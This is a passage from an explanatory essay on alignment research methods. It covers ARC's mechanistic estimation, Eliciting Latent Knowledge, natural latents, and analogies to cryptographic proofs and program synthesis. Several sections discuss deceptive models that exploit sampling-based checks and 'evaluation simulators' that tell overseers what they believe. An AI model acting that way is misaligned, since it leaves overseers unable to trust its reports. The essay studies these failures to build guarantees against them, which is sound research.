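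ARC then changed the statement again, since an explanation is no use if nobody can find it. In the "train and explain" version, a second algorithm tracks the network during training and builds the explanation along the way, taking about as long as the training itself. The more recent Alignment Research Center overview gives another reason to track the training. Most cryptographers believe that people can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns anything from its code beyond its output for each input. If a network's weights could be scrambled this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case.

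By late 2025, ARC had an estimator that competes with sampling on a geometric toy problem, the overlap of randomly chosen half-spaces, and on a few similar problems. It had successful experiments and a sketch of a proof for simple layered networks with random weights, and partial results for two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. The overview, from about a year after ARC formulated the principle, calls the estimator for random layered networks one of the programme's "crown jewels". *Low probability estimation*, a talk on related work, reports that in at least some experiments, methods that use a network's internal structure estimate the probability of rare outputs better than naive sampling does.

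These results are about mostly random networks, but the danger is in trained ones. The overview says that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial case of turning learned structure into advice for an estimator. Its author says that good toy examples would be a huge win and that continued failure would be a huge red flag.

### What does "mechanistic" mean?

The principle is not fully formal, because "mechanistic" has no definition. Without the mechanistic requirement, ordinary sampling would satisfy the principle. ARC wants to exclude sampling because sampling relies on the assumption that a model behaves on untested inputs as it does on tested ones, and a deceptive model would exploit that assumption.

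Banning randomness isn't enough to define a mechanistic estimator. In their 2022 paper, Christiano and colleagues point out that a program could choose its test inputs with a complicated fixed formula, which would involve no randomness but still reveal nothing about why the model behaves as it does. The ban is also too strict, because according to the overview, a mechanistic estimator may choose at random which inputs to examine, as long as it doesn't assume that the rest are similar.

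Suppose a function takes ten-bit inputs and returns 1 on the first hundred inputs checked. A sampling method would estimate the function's average as 1. A mechanistic estimator that starts with a guess of zero would return 100/1,024, or about 0.1, because it has been given no explanation of why the other 924 inputs should behave the same way. If the function always returns 1, the estimator will be badly wrong until somebody supplies that explanation.

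The overview's working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour, "for any object". The last three words close another loophole, that of building a complicated object from the model's internals and sampling that instead. The author still says ARC has no clear definition.

Counterexamples have repeatedly shown where ARC's concepts were too vague and have ruled out several attempts to fix them, but they have not produced the missing definition. ARC made much of its recent progress by choosing a test that it could apply without a formal definition of "mechanistic", which was whether a method does at least as well as sampling. *Competing with sampling* says that ARC's researchers have strong enough opinions about the word for the statement to guide their work. Relying on these opinions resembles Christiano's tolerance for imprecise stories about AI systems, and it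 has the same weakness, since an outsider may not share the researchers' opinions.

### Matolcsi's objection

David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), pressed this point in three posts that ARC recommended in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*. Some things about a network are accidents that nobody can or should explain. Once ARC admits this, he argues in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, its goal is unclear, because nobody has said which regularities need an explanation and which one may simply observe. After 15 months at ARC, he wrote more bluntly in *David Matolcsi's Shortform* that either ARC's research direction was fundamentally unsound or he was still misunderstanding some of the basics.

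A researcher who later returned to ARC replied that by 2026 ARC had much clearer answers to most of Matolcsi's questions. He wasn't sure that Matolcsi would find them comforting, but he thought they were bolder and easier to prove wrong. The sampling principle suggests that an explanation is good enough if the estimator can use it to match sampling. Suppose that a circuit's output depends on only ten of its hundred input bits, and that it outputs 1 for 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation should include the fact that only ten bits matter. It doesn't have to account for the 49 percent, which may be an accident, because the estimator can find that figure by checking the combinations. ARC has no conjecture about whether such an explanation is also good enough to tell a real diamond from a fake.

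Even a perfect estimator would need a defined quantity to estimate. The overview says ARC's plan requires a mathematically well-defined function that scores a model's outputs or the resulting states of the world, and calls this the most neglected part of the agenda. It suggests deferring to the user's future self on hard questions, but the AI system would have to make the world better by that person's eventual judgment without influencing them to judge it favourably. This is close to Wentworth's starting point, the need for a pointer to human values.

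### Which representations are beliefs?

ELK also leaves the word "knows" undefined. To predict that people will be fooled, a predictor has to represent both that the diamond is gone and that its owner believes it is there. A researcher who finds both representations inside the network still has to decide which is the predictor's own belief. If beliefs are defined as the representations that guide a system's behaviour, a human simulator would believe that the diamond is safe, even if it also represents that the diamond is gone, because its answers depend on its representation of what the owner would believe.

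Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, propose a formal definition. They describe the world with a causal influence diagram, a graph in which arrows show which facts influence others, what an agent can observe when it makes a decision, and what its reward depends on. An agent's beliefs are a second diagram, its subjective model of the world. Its answer y to a question about Y is honest if

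P(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ P(Y = y′ | what the agent observes)

for every other possible answer y′, where P is the probability in the subjective model. Honesty is then different from truthfulness. A weather reporter that gives sunshine a probability of 70 percent is honest if it answers "sunny", even if the sky turns out to be cloudy. Friedl and colleagues prove that the two coincide, in suitable environments, for a sufficiently capable agent that is in a position to guess correctly.

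The definition makes "honest" exact once somebody has the subjective model. It doesn't provide a method for finding that model in a neural network, or for deciding which of the predictor's two representations belongs in it. It also assumes that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, which leaves out the mismatch of concepts central to the ELK report. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch may make ELK hard even to define.

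### An impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues define solving ELK as finding a training strategy that produces an agent that answers questions honestly and is robustly capable. A robustly capable agent earns the highest expected reward under every change to its environment. An evaluator rewards the agent for each answer that matches the evaluator's own best guess. An agent that always gives that best guess is an evaluation simulator, a generalization of the human simulator.

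They prove two results about this setting. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator, because it gets the most reward by repeating the mistakes. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, provided the training strategy is indifferent between agents equally capable on the training data.

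Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and every label in the training data is right. An agent that recognizes correct code and an agent that predicts the engineer's verdict then give the same answers on that data and earn the same reward. They differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice, and the training data contains no such code. Reward alone therefore gives no basis for choosing between them.

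Christiano would have counted an impossibility result as a victory, and he hoped it would show what any working approach needs. The theorem does identify one requirement, which is some way to prefer an honest agent over a simulator with the same reward. But the ELK report had already reached that conclusion, and most of its proposals were attempts to supply the preference. The theorem doesn't cover penalties on complexity or computation time, because these can favor one of two equally capable agents. It also doesn't cover consistency checks on cases where people would be fooled, because it assumes that training rewards each answer separately and that the evaluator is never wrong in training.

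The conclusion is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. The theorem shows that an indifferent strategy may produce a simulator, but not how likely this is. Real training is probably not indifferent, since gradient descent finds some solutions more easily than others, though nobody has shown that it favours honest ones. To rule out a solution to ELK, someone would have to prove that no practical preference selects the honest agent in every plausible case. ARC's counterexamples suggest how such a proof might begin, but each defeats only one kind of preference.

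## What happens when exact definitions are attacked?

Some of ARC's candidate estimators had exact definitions and still gave absurd answers. A counterexample like that shows that the definition, the theorem or an assumption about the world has to change, but not which one.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos wrote about this choice in *Proofs and Refutations*, a dialogue based on the history of Euler's formula for polyhedra. The formula is V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, so the formula holds. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4.

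A defender of the formula can exclude the hollow cube by saying that a polyhedron is a single connected surface, so the hollow cube is two polyhedra. Lakatos calls this monster-barring. Another response is to restrict the claim to convex polyhedra, which have no hollows or dents. This is safe, but it leaves out many dented shapes that fit the formula.

Lakatos preferred to look for the step of the proof that fails. Cauchy's proof begins by removing one face and stretching the rest of the surface flat. This doesn't work for the hollow cube, because removing an outer face leaves the inner surface closed. The defender can make the failed step, or lemma, a condition in the definition, so that the theorem covers only polyhedra whose surfaces stretch flat in this way. Other counterexamples break other steps and lead to further conditions. For example, a small cube standing in the middle of a larger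 cube's top face makes that face ring-shaped, and the formula gives 3 instead of 2.

### Two harmless leaks

Wentworth's radio leak example has a similar problem. One reader objected that engineers may measure every output correctly and still fail because they overlooked an interaction between parts.

Suppose a device holds a secret bit K and an internal noise bit N, which are independent and fair. Its radio signal is R = N. Its power use is E = K xor N, which is 1 if K and N differ and 0 if they match.

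| K | N | Radio R | Power E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The radio signal is just the noise, so it contains no information about K. The power use doesn't either. If E is 1, for example, K is 0 in one of the two possible rows and 1 in the other. But an attacker who records both signals can calculate R xor E, which always equals K. In terms of mutual information,

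I(K; R, E) = I(K; R) + I(K; E | R) = 0 + 1 = 1 bit

where the last term is what E reveals to someone who already has R. The power signal is K encrypted with a one-time pad, and the radio broadcasts the key.

If one team tests the radio and another tests the power supply, both will correctly report zero mutual information with the secret K. Testing every pair of outputs isn't enough either, since the noise could be spread over three outputs so that all three together reveal K, but any two reveal nothing about it. The engineers need to require zero mutual information between K and the entire joint record of what the adversary sees while watching.

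The requirement that each leak contain no information about the secret failed, but the formula for mutual information didn't change. The proof that such a leak is harmless relied on the unstated assumption that the attacker had nothing else to combine with it, and the new requirement makes this assumption explicit. Lakatos preferred this kind of repair, but it makes the engineers' job harder because they can no longer approve parts separately.

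The reader who raised the objection thought the definition was still useful for organizing a defender's thinking. Someone replied that a guarantee is also useful when it fails. If a secret leaks despite a valid proof, one of the stated assumptions must be false, so the engineers learn that they have overlooked something.

### Natural latents

People have attacked one of Wentworth's own definitions in more detail. A latent variable is a variable in an agent's model that the agent doesn't observe directly, such as the bias of a die. Two agents may make the same predictions using different latents. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure that its latents are a function of the other's. The ELK team faced a similar question about a predictor whose concepts differ from people's.

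Their answer is the natural latent conditions. For observations X₁ and X₂, a latent Λ is natural if it satisfies two of them:

- Mediation: once you know Λ, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂, or I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) = 0.
- Redundancy: either observation alone tells you everything about Λ that both together do, or I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) = 0 and I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) = 0.

*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* uses the example of a thousand rolls of a biased die, split into the first 500 and the last 500. If you know the bias, the first half doesn't help you predict the second, so the bias satisfies mediation. Either half gives you roughly the same information about the bias, so it approximately satisfies redundancy too. The bias is therefore approximately a natural latent. A complete list of the rolls satisfies mediation but not redundancy, because neither half contains the other half's rolls.

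The reason for the guarantee is easiest to see if an agent can calculate Λ exactly from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone. Suppose a second agent has a latent M that satisfies mediation. Once we know M, anything calculated from X₁ is independent of anything calculated from X₂. Λ is both, so it must be independent of itself, which is possible only if M leaves no doubt about its value. Small errors do little harm here, because

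H(Λ | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(Λ | X₁) + H(Λ | X₂)

where H(Λ | M) is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after learning M. If each term on the right is 0.01 bits, the remaining uncertainty is at most 0.03 bits. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives an alternative proof of the paper's first theorem in this language.

The guarantee assumes that the two agents make the same predictions. Wentworth and his co-author also found a counterexample showing that similar predictions are not enough. Suppose Alice and Bob are predicting two random million-bit strings. Alice expects the second string to copy the first, with a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance that they are unrelated. Bob expects them to be unrelated, with a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance of a copy. The whole string is a natural latent for Alice, while a latent containing no information is natural for Bob. Each latent satisfies its agent's conditions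 to within about 2⁻³⁰ bits, or a billionth of a bit.

Alice's and Bob's distributions differ by at most about 50 bits on a standard measure, yet their latents differ by a million. The definition and the exact theorem are still correct, but the assumption that two agents agree exactly will rarely hold in the real world, so both apply to fewer pairs of agents than one might have hoped.

### The resampling theorem

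Natural latents also have to be approximate for a simpler reason. If every combination of X₁ and X₂ is possible, exact redundancy forces Λ to have the same distribution whatever the observations are, so the agent can learn nothing about them from Λ. Informative natural latents in such a world can satisfy redundancy only approximately, so the definition has to specify what counts as approximate.

Researchers usually measured the error with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q, it is

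D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

which is roughly the cost of predicting with Q when the truth is P. The redundancy error for X₂ compares the real distribution with one in which Λ depends only on X₂.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, claimed that an agent could make one of the redundancy conditions exact without greatly increasing the error in the other. The agent looks only at X₂ and draws a new latent, Λ′, from the distribution of Λ given X₂. By construction, X₁ provides no information about Λ′ beyond what X₂ provides. According to the theorem, if both original redundancy errors were at most ε, the error in the other condition would be at most 9ε for Λ′. This was a step in a larger argument that if a good natural latent exists, there is also one nearly as good that has no randomness of its own.

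The proof first shrinks all the errors by replacing Λ with a constant most of the time. It then approximates KL divergence by an ordinary squared distance, on the claim that this is accurate for small errors. Finally, it adds three distances of at most √(ε/2) each and doubles the square of their sum, which gives a bound of 9ε. A computer search seemed to support the theorem, since the worst cases it found suggested a limit of about 8ε.

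In a comment on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Jeremy Gillen reported that he and Alfred Harwood had found a case where the error grew more than tenfold. They had also found the faulty step. The approximation is accurate when the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1, and shrinking both by the same factor doesn't change that ratio.

For example, let P give two outcomes equal probability, while Q gives them 1 percent and 99 percent. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence is 1.61 and the approximation gives 0.90. If the latent is constant 99.9 percent of the time, the values become 0.00161 and 0.00090. Both are small, but the approximation is still too low by the same proportion.

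### Why the search missed it

Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own search, with almost all the probability on one outcome, but had attributed them to numerical error. The people who found the counterexample made the same assumption at first, and one of them spent a day looking for a bug. They then switched to software that could handle such tiny probabilities more reliably. They later found cases in which the ratio grew without limit, so replacing 9 with a larger number would not make the theorem true.

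An example with two smoke detectors shows how this can happen. The first detector goes off with probability w, and the second always goes off with it. The second also goes off alone with probability w. Let Λ be 1 if the first goes off and 0 otherwise.

You can determine Λ exactly from the first detector. You can also determine it from the second when the second is silent, but when the second goes off, there is an even chance that the first did too, which leaves one bit of uncertainty about Λ. The second goes off with probability 2w, so the error is 2w bits. If w is tiny, Λ is nearly redundant.

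Suppose we now resample from the second detector. Λ′ is 0 if that detector is silent and depends on a coin flip if it goes off. Someone who hears only the first detector will nearly always hear silence, and cannot tell when the second is sounding and Λ′ might be 1. The resulting error is approximately (w/2)(log₂(1/w) + 0.44) bits.

| Probability w | Original error in bits | New error ÷ original error |
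|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻³ | 2.6 |
| 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 10 |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 2 × 10⁻³⁰ | 25 |
| 10⁻⁹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁹⁰ | 75 |

The theorem requires every outcome to have positive probability, but giving the missing combinations a probability far smaller than w would hardly change these figures. The ratio passes 9 only when w is around one in fifty billion, so a search among ordinary probabilities would find nothing wrong.

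The smoke detector example refutes the resampling theorem, but not the larger claim about latents without randomness, because the original Λ is already such a latent. Lakatos distinguishes counterexamples to a conclusion from counterexamples to a step in the argument for it, which may leave the conclusion true. The same case can be either, depending on which claim one is defending.

### A different measure of error

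After checking the counterexample, the pair thought it was more than 80 percent likely to be a fundamental and fatal flaw in a large part of their theory. They began testing replacements in public. Lorell refuted the most general version of one conjecture with a numerical search, but the pair proved a narrower version about the redundancy conditions.

On 31 October 2025, Lorell published a new proof that resampling works if one measures errors by Jensen–Shannon divergence instead. This compares each distribution with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

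JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

M is an equal mix of the two distributions, so neither can give any outcome more than twice the probability that M gives it. Jensen–Shannon divergence therefore never exceeds one bit, while KL divergence has no upper limit. When only the second smoke detector goes off, Λ′ has an even chance of being 1, but someone relying on the first detector would put the chance at about w/2. KL divergence uses the ratio between these two probabilities, which grows without limit as w shrinks. With Jensen–Shannon divergence, the original error is about 0.62w bits and the new one about 0.56w bits, however small w is.

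The square root of Jensen–Shannon divergence also satisfies the triangle inequality, which the failed proof needed and tried to get through an approximation. By Lorell's theorem, after resampling from either observation, one redundancy error is zero and the other errors are at most five times the sum of the three original errors. Unlike the earlier theorem, it covers mediation as well as redundancy.

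In Lakatos's terms, Lorell built the broken lemma into the definition of "approximately". The conditions for an exact natural latent didn't change. The theorem about KL divergence is still false, and the new theorem is about a different kind of error.

It is less clear whether Jensen–Shannon divergence is the right kind of measure. Lorell wasn't sure that all their work should switch to it, and wanted a better reason for the choice than that it made the proof work. One commenter argued that anybody who wishes KL divergence were symmetric is probably using the wrong tool, because its asymmetry comes from treating one distribution as the truth. Jensen–Shannon divergence also has a meaning, since it measures how much you learn from a single sample about which of the two distributions it came from. But this is a worrying standard for alignment, because a sample will hardly ever include the rare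 cases that a strong optimizer may find. KL divergence doesn't solve this problem, because it is also an average, but it penalizes extreme overconfidence more heavily.

The larger claim was still open in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, Harwood's follow-up with Gillen. For any two observations X and Y, the latent can be a copy of X, a copy of Y, or a constant. The best of these has an error no larger than the smallest of I(X; Y), H(X | Y) and H(Y | X). The claim would follow from a proof that every latent, random or not, has at least a fixed fraction of that error. In the main family of distributions that Gillen tested, the best deterministic latent had at most about twice the error of the best random one, and other families gave similar results. These results are encouraging, but the refuted theorem also had numerical support of this kind.

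Some researchers who look for exact definitions also pay for attempts to break their conjectures. *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, about a related question on redundancy, offers a bounty that may be partly paid for a counterexample, with the amount depending on how thoroughly it "kills hope of any theorem vaguely along the lines intended".

### From attack stories to semantic security

Cryptographers have been attacking each other's definitions for much longer than alignment researchers have. They arrived at the definition of semantic security, which Christiano cites as a precedent, by coming up with stories about how someone might learn a secret.

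One such story shows why the obvious definition of secure encryption is too weak. Under that definition, a scheme is secure if nobody can recover a message from its encrypted form, or ciphertext. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the recipient can decrypt it. If the same message always produces the same ciphertext, an attacker who expects the answer "yes" or "no" can encrypt both words and see which one matches, without reversing the encryption. The scheme might still protect a long random message, so the failure is in the definition.

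Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced semantic security in the early 1980s. It requires that whatever a practical attacker can work out about a message from its ciphertext, someone who sees only the message's length could work out almost as well. In a simpler, equivalent test, the attacker chooses two messages of equal length, receives an encryption of one, and guesses which it is. The scheme passes if no practical attacker does noticeably better than a coin flip. The scheme in the story fails because the attacker can choose "yes" and "no " (with a space to make the lengths match), encrypt both, and see which result matches the ciphertext. To pass, encryption has to involve randomness, so that the same message can produce many different ciphertexts.

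Christiano's second example in *My research methodology* is zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Researchers working on them relied on intuitive ideas of "cheating" and "learning" before they could define those terms. He says cryptographers still go back to informal stories when they need a new definition. Most theoretical computer scientists move past this informal stage quickly, but he acknowledges that alignment researchers have not. He attributes part of the difference to theoretical computer science's growing dislike of problems that are hard to formalize, and notes that few people have tried his approach to alignment.

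### A proof about SSH

Semantic security covers an attacker who only reads ciphertexts. An attacker on a network can also alter them and watch how the receiver reacts. Cryptographers therefore use stronger definitions that allow the attacker to submit ciphertexts other than the one under attack for decryption.

In *Breaking and Provably Repairing the SSH Authenticated Encryption Scheme*, Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2002) found that the encryption in SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers securely, was insecure. They proposed several fixes and proved that the repaired versions were secure. They also introduced definitions for receivers that keep track of earlier messages.

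Seven years later, *Plaintext Recovery Attacks against SSH* (Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, 2009) demonstrated an attack on OpenSSH, a widely used implementation. The attack could recover 14 bits of a chosen block of text with probability 2⁻¹⁴, or 32 bits with probability 2⁻¹⁸. A random guess at 14 bits succeeds just as often, but the attacker could verify the result. For 32 bits, the attack was also about 16,000 times more likely to succeed than a guess. It worked against both the version in use and a version covered by the 2002 proof.

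Albrecht and colleagues explain why the existing proofs did not cover their attack. The 2002 model treated each ciphertext as a complete unit, which the receiver decrypts in one step and then accepts or rejects. A real SSH receiver gets a stream of bytes in pieces. It has to decrypt the message's length and act on it before the whole message has arrived and can be checked. Its behaviour could therefore reveal information that the model didn't include.

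As with the radio and power signals, the proof was about an adversary who saw less than the real one did. The theorem was still valid for the model, but the model's assumption about how receivers work was false. In response, Paterson and Watson (2010), in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, defined security in a way that allows for messages arriving in pieces and for a receiver that stores the pieces until it has enough. They proved that SSH meets this definition in counter mode, which applies the underlying cipher differently from the mode that was attacked. In a talk on the paper, they describe the model behind the 2002 proof as only a slight extension of the usual one.

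The new definition and claim combine two of Lakatos's responses. The definition includes the receiver behaviour that the old proof left out, and the claim is restricted to counter mode. The claim also depends on assumptions about the cipher and about the code that detects altered messages.

The definition changed again in 2012, when Boldyreva and colleagues published a more general model of decryption in fragments. *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites* (2016) used a "corrected and extended" version of that model to prove the security of several other encryption modes, based on detailed descriptions of how OpenSSH implements them. It also showed that these modes lack some other desirable properties, such as hiding where one message ends and the next begins. Defining those properties let people say exactly what the earlier guarantees left out, though it didn't make the modes less secure.

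### Should this record make people pessimistic?

Wei Dai thinks cryptography's history is bad news for alignment. Cryptographers took decades to refine "security" into definitions that cover attackers who can choose ciphertexts, and then to find schemes that meet them. Dai says the earliest deployed public-key algorithms all turned out to be broken, even though later ones built on them. He expects alignment concepts to be harder to define and alignment experiments harder to run. Researchers may therefore have only roughly correct ideas when they need exact ones. He worries that this could be worse than having no ideas, because developers might feel safe enough to build more dangerous systems.

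Christiano replied that people don't expect a security proof to rule out every attack. He had written proofs himself that covered large classes of attacks without trying to cover them all. He also expected that theorists could describe attacks on almost any real system that has a security proof.

He proposed SSH as a test of this view. After skimming a theoretical model of the protocol, he guessed that somebody already knew of an important weakness in it. If nobody did, he thought an interested layperson could probably find one with moderate effort.

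The 2009 attack gives him partial support. In an advisory from the previous November, OpenSSH (2008) described it as substantially similar to a weakness that Bellare and colleagues had first described in 2002. But the OpenSSH team had only a brief description of the attack and complained about the missing technical details. If the similarity was real, experts knew about a closely related weakness at the time of the proof, and the proof still covered a version that the later attack could break. Evidently, researchers can describe an attack without noticing that their model leaves it out.

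Dai's argument about time holds whether or not theorists could have foreseen the attack. Researchers needed several rounds to model one part of SSH correctly, even with a published specification and code that anyone could test. They could also fix the software after each failure. The natural latents theorem lasted only about six weeks, but it was a statement about probabilities that a computer could check. Alignment researchers may be unable to run such checks or fix failures if the first clear counterexample to their definition is a powerful system already in use. Christiano didn't claim to have settled the matter, and he asked whether Dai thought correct proofs were impractical in cryptography too or only much harder to get for AI.

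## When does either method give a guarantee?

The 2002 proof about SSH covered every attack that its model allowed, including attacks nobody had thought of. Alignment researchers would like to make a claim of the same form about an AI system. In the comments on *My research methodology*, one reader described Christiano's goal as a statement that we can write as

∃x ∀y P(x, y)

where x is an alignment scheme, y is a plausible world, and P(x, y) means that x is safe in y. In words, there is a scheme that is safe in every plausible world. To prove this, someone has to find x, decide which worlds count as plausible, and define "safe". Researchers who look for exact definitions work mostly on P. A Builder supplies candidates for x, and a Breaker supplies troublesome examples of y.

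### The order of the quantifiers

The claim is weaker if ∀ ("for every") comes before ∃ ("there is"). ∀y ∃x P(x, y) means that every plausible world has some scheme that is safe in it. For example, one scheme might be safe only if neural networks learn human-like concepts, and another only if they don't. Each world then has a safe scheme, but developers who don't know which world they are in may pick the wrong one. Christiano wants a single scheme that works either way.

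If both symbols are ∃, the claim is only that some scheme is safe in some world. A programmer can easily ask for this by mistake. In an example from University of Washington course notes, a programmer wants a constant c such that c × x = x + x for every whole number x. The answer is c = 2. But if the programmer gives a solver the equation and leaves both c and x open, the solver returns c = 0 and x = 0, which satisfies the equation, though c = 0 fails for every other x.

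A demonstration in which an AI system behaves well is like the solver's answer. It shows that the system is safe in one situation and may be good evidence about similar ones, but the claim that the system is safe in every situation needs a separate argument.

### A loop from program synthesis

The same reader described a general procedure for problems of the form ∃x ∀y P(x, y):

1. Choose a scheme x and start an empty list of counterexamples.
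2. Look for a world y in which x is unsafe. If there isn't one, stop.
3. Add y to the list, then look for a scheme that is safe in every world on the list.
4. Take the new scheme back to step 2.

This procedure avoids searching over schemes and worlds at once, because the scheme is fixed in step 2 and the list of worlds is short in step 3. Builder–breaker and counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, a technique for writing software, both follow this pattern.

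*Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006) presented SKETCH, a programming language that uses such a loop. A programmer writes a program with holes in place of the difficult parts, and a separate specification of what the finished program should do. The specification is often a slow but simple program with the right behaviour. One solver proposes ways to fill the holes, and another looks for an input on which the completed program differs from the specification.

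Suppose the program multiplies its input by a missing constant, and the specification adds the input to itself. If the first test input is 0, every constant fits, so the first solver might propose 0. The second solver finds that an input of 5 then gives 0 instead of 10. The only constant that fits both inputs is 2, and the second solver finds no input for which it fails.

*Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) describes completing a program that has holes in it as a game. One player fills the holes to make the program succeed, and an adversary chooses the input to make it fail. The first player has to fill the holes in a single way that works for every input, just as an alignment scheme has to work in whichever world it faces, which no one knows in advance.

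The loop often needs only a handful of counterexamples, even for some incomplete programs with more than 2³⁰⁰ possible completions and up to 2¹²⁸ inputs. In one program for the AES encryption cipher, the solvers filled in more than 1,024 constants of 32 bits each after trying 600 candidates. Solar-Lezama attributes this to an "empirical hypothesis" that a few inputs are usually enough to rule out every wrong completion. He acknowledges that people can construct programs for which the hypothesis is false, and the loop may then have to go through every input.

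The speed is encouraging for builder–breaker because it means a short list of well-chosen failures can rule out an enormous number of bad schemes. But it isn't a reason to trust the scheme that is left. In program synthesis, people trust the result because the second solver checks it against the specification for every input up to a stated size.

One of the 2006 examples is Karatsuba multiplication, a fast way to multiply large numbers. The solvers completed a program for it and proved the program correct only for numbers of one small, fixed size. Solar-Lezama and colleagues note that the program works for numbers of any size, but they left a general mechanical proof to future work. Anyone who uses it on larger numbers is relying on the mathematics of Karatsuba's method rather than on the solvers' proof.

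### A toy case

A small example shows what can go wrong. We want a whole number x that is at least as large as every whole number y from 0 to 10. The Builder starts with x = 3 and, after each counterexample, picks the smallest x that is at least as large as all the counterexamples so far.

| How the Breaker searches | Counterexamples | Final x | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the smallest counterexample | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 10 | Yes |
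| Returns the largest counterexample | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| Returns the smallest counterexample, but only looks up to 8 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 8 | No |

A Breaker who returns the smallest counterexample takes seven rounds to reach the right answer, and one who returns the largest gets there in a single round. The Breaker who checks only up to 8 stops when x reaches 8 and reports success, even though 9 and 10 are still counterexamples. The Builder did nothing wrong, and the mistake can't be detected from the record of the five rounds.

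The loop therefore gives a guarantee only if P is defined and the Breaker's search is complete, meaning it finds a counterexample whenever one exists. The incomplete search still supports the narrower claim that x = 8 works for every y up to 8. Christiano's assumptions about the world narrow his claim in the same way.

The Breaker has much less to do for an impossibility result. If the rules forbid any x above 9, the single counterexample y = 10 rules out every allowed x, and the loop ends in step 3. The Breaker doesn't have to check any other y, but somebody does have to show that no allowed x can deal with this one. Likewise, one hard case could show that worst-case alignment is impossible, but only with an argument that covers every possible scheme, including those nobody has proposed.

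The loop may also never end. If neither x nor y has an upper limit, no x is large enough, but the Builder can answer every counterexample with a larger x. Each repair fixes the last failure, which might look like progress. In builder–breaker, too, a series of successful repairs is weak evidence that a final scheme exists. Better evidence would be that the failure stories are becoming less plausible, or that new schemes handle cases the Builder hadn't considered.

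### What a Breaker's silence means

*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) distinguishes two queries that a program can send to a checker. If the candidate is wrong, a correctness query always returns a counterexample, but a counterexample query returns one only if the checker finds it. Programmers use counterexample queries when no procedure can decide correctness in every case.

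A human Breaker answers only the weaker query. When researchers stop finding failure stories, there may be none, or the researchers may have run out of ideas. One commenter pointed out that Christiano's stated goal is a scheme for which people can't think of a plausible failure, which is not the same as a scheme that has none. Christiano replied that the difference wouldn't matter until somebody had a scheme nobody could break. At that point, he said, "the game kind of flips around", and researchers try to explain why no failure story is possible. They may have a strong argument for security if they succeed, and otherwise they keep working on one side or the other, with more emphasis on practical work.

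A guarantee could come from the flipped game, in which someone argues that no bad outcome is possible. That person has to say which outcomes the argument covers and which worlds it allows. A Breaker in the original game can describe a system that kills everyone without defining "safe", because nobody disputes that the outcome is bad. Christiano can therefore reasonably accept imprecise stories while he is rejecting schemes, but they can't support the final claim that no bad outcome is possible.

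A complete search helps only if someone can tell whether what it finds is a failure. Programmers sometimes have no specification that a computer can check, for example when they are working out what deliberately obscured malware does. Jha and Seshia describe a method for such cases. If two candidate programs agree on every example so far, a solver finds an input on which they differ. Someone then determines the right output for that input, which eliminates at least one of the candidates.

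This does not solve the ELK team's problem. A solver could in principle construct a case where the direct translator and the human simulator disagree, but someone would then have to determine whether the diamond was really there, which nobody can do in these cases.

### Are some counterexamples better than others?

Jha and Seshia study whether simplifying counterexamples, as Christiano does with his failure stories, helps a learner. In their model, the learner has to identify a hidden set of whole numbers from a known family of sets. It receives members of the hidden set one at a time. It can also propose a set and ask for a counterexample, a number in the proposed set that isn't in the hidden set.

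A checker that always returns the smallest counterexample is provably no more powerful than one that returns an arbitrary counterexample, because the learner can find the smallest one for itself. If the checker returns 50, the learner can ask about each smaller number in its proposal separately until the checker rejects one. "Powerful" here refers to which families of sets a learner can eventually identify, not how quickly.

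Choosing small counterexamples does not always speed up the search. In the toy case, the largest counterexample rules out the most candidates, though people sometimes prefer small ones because they expect them to rule out more. A simple failure story may still be the best choice for human researchers, since they can understand and check it, even when another would eliminate more schemes.

Jha and Seshia claim that a checker is strictly less powerful if it returns only counterexamples below a fixed limit, but their proof doesn't account for the members of the hidden set that the learner also receives. The proof uses hidden sets of the form "all numbers above some threshold". They argue that if the threshold is higher than the checker's limit, the learner can't tell one threshold from another. But the learner can guess the threshold from the smallest member it has received so far, and it will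 eventually be right without any counterexamples.

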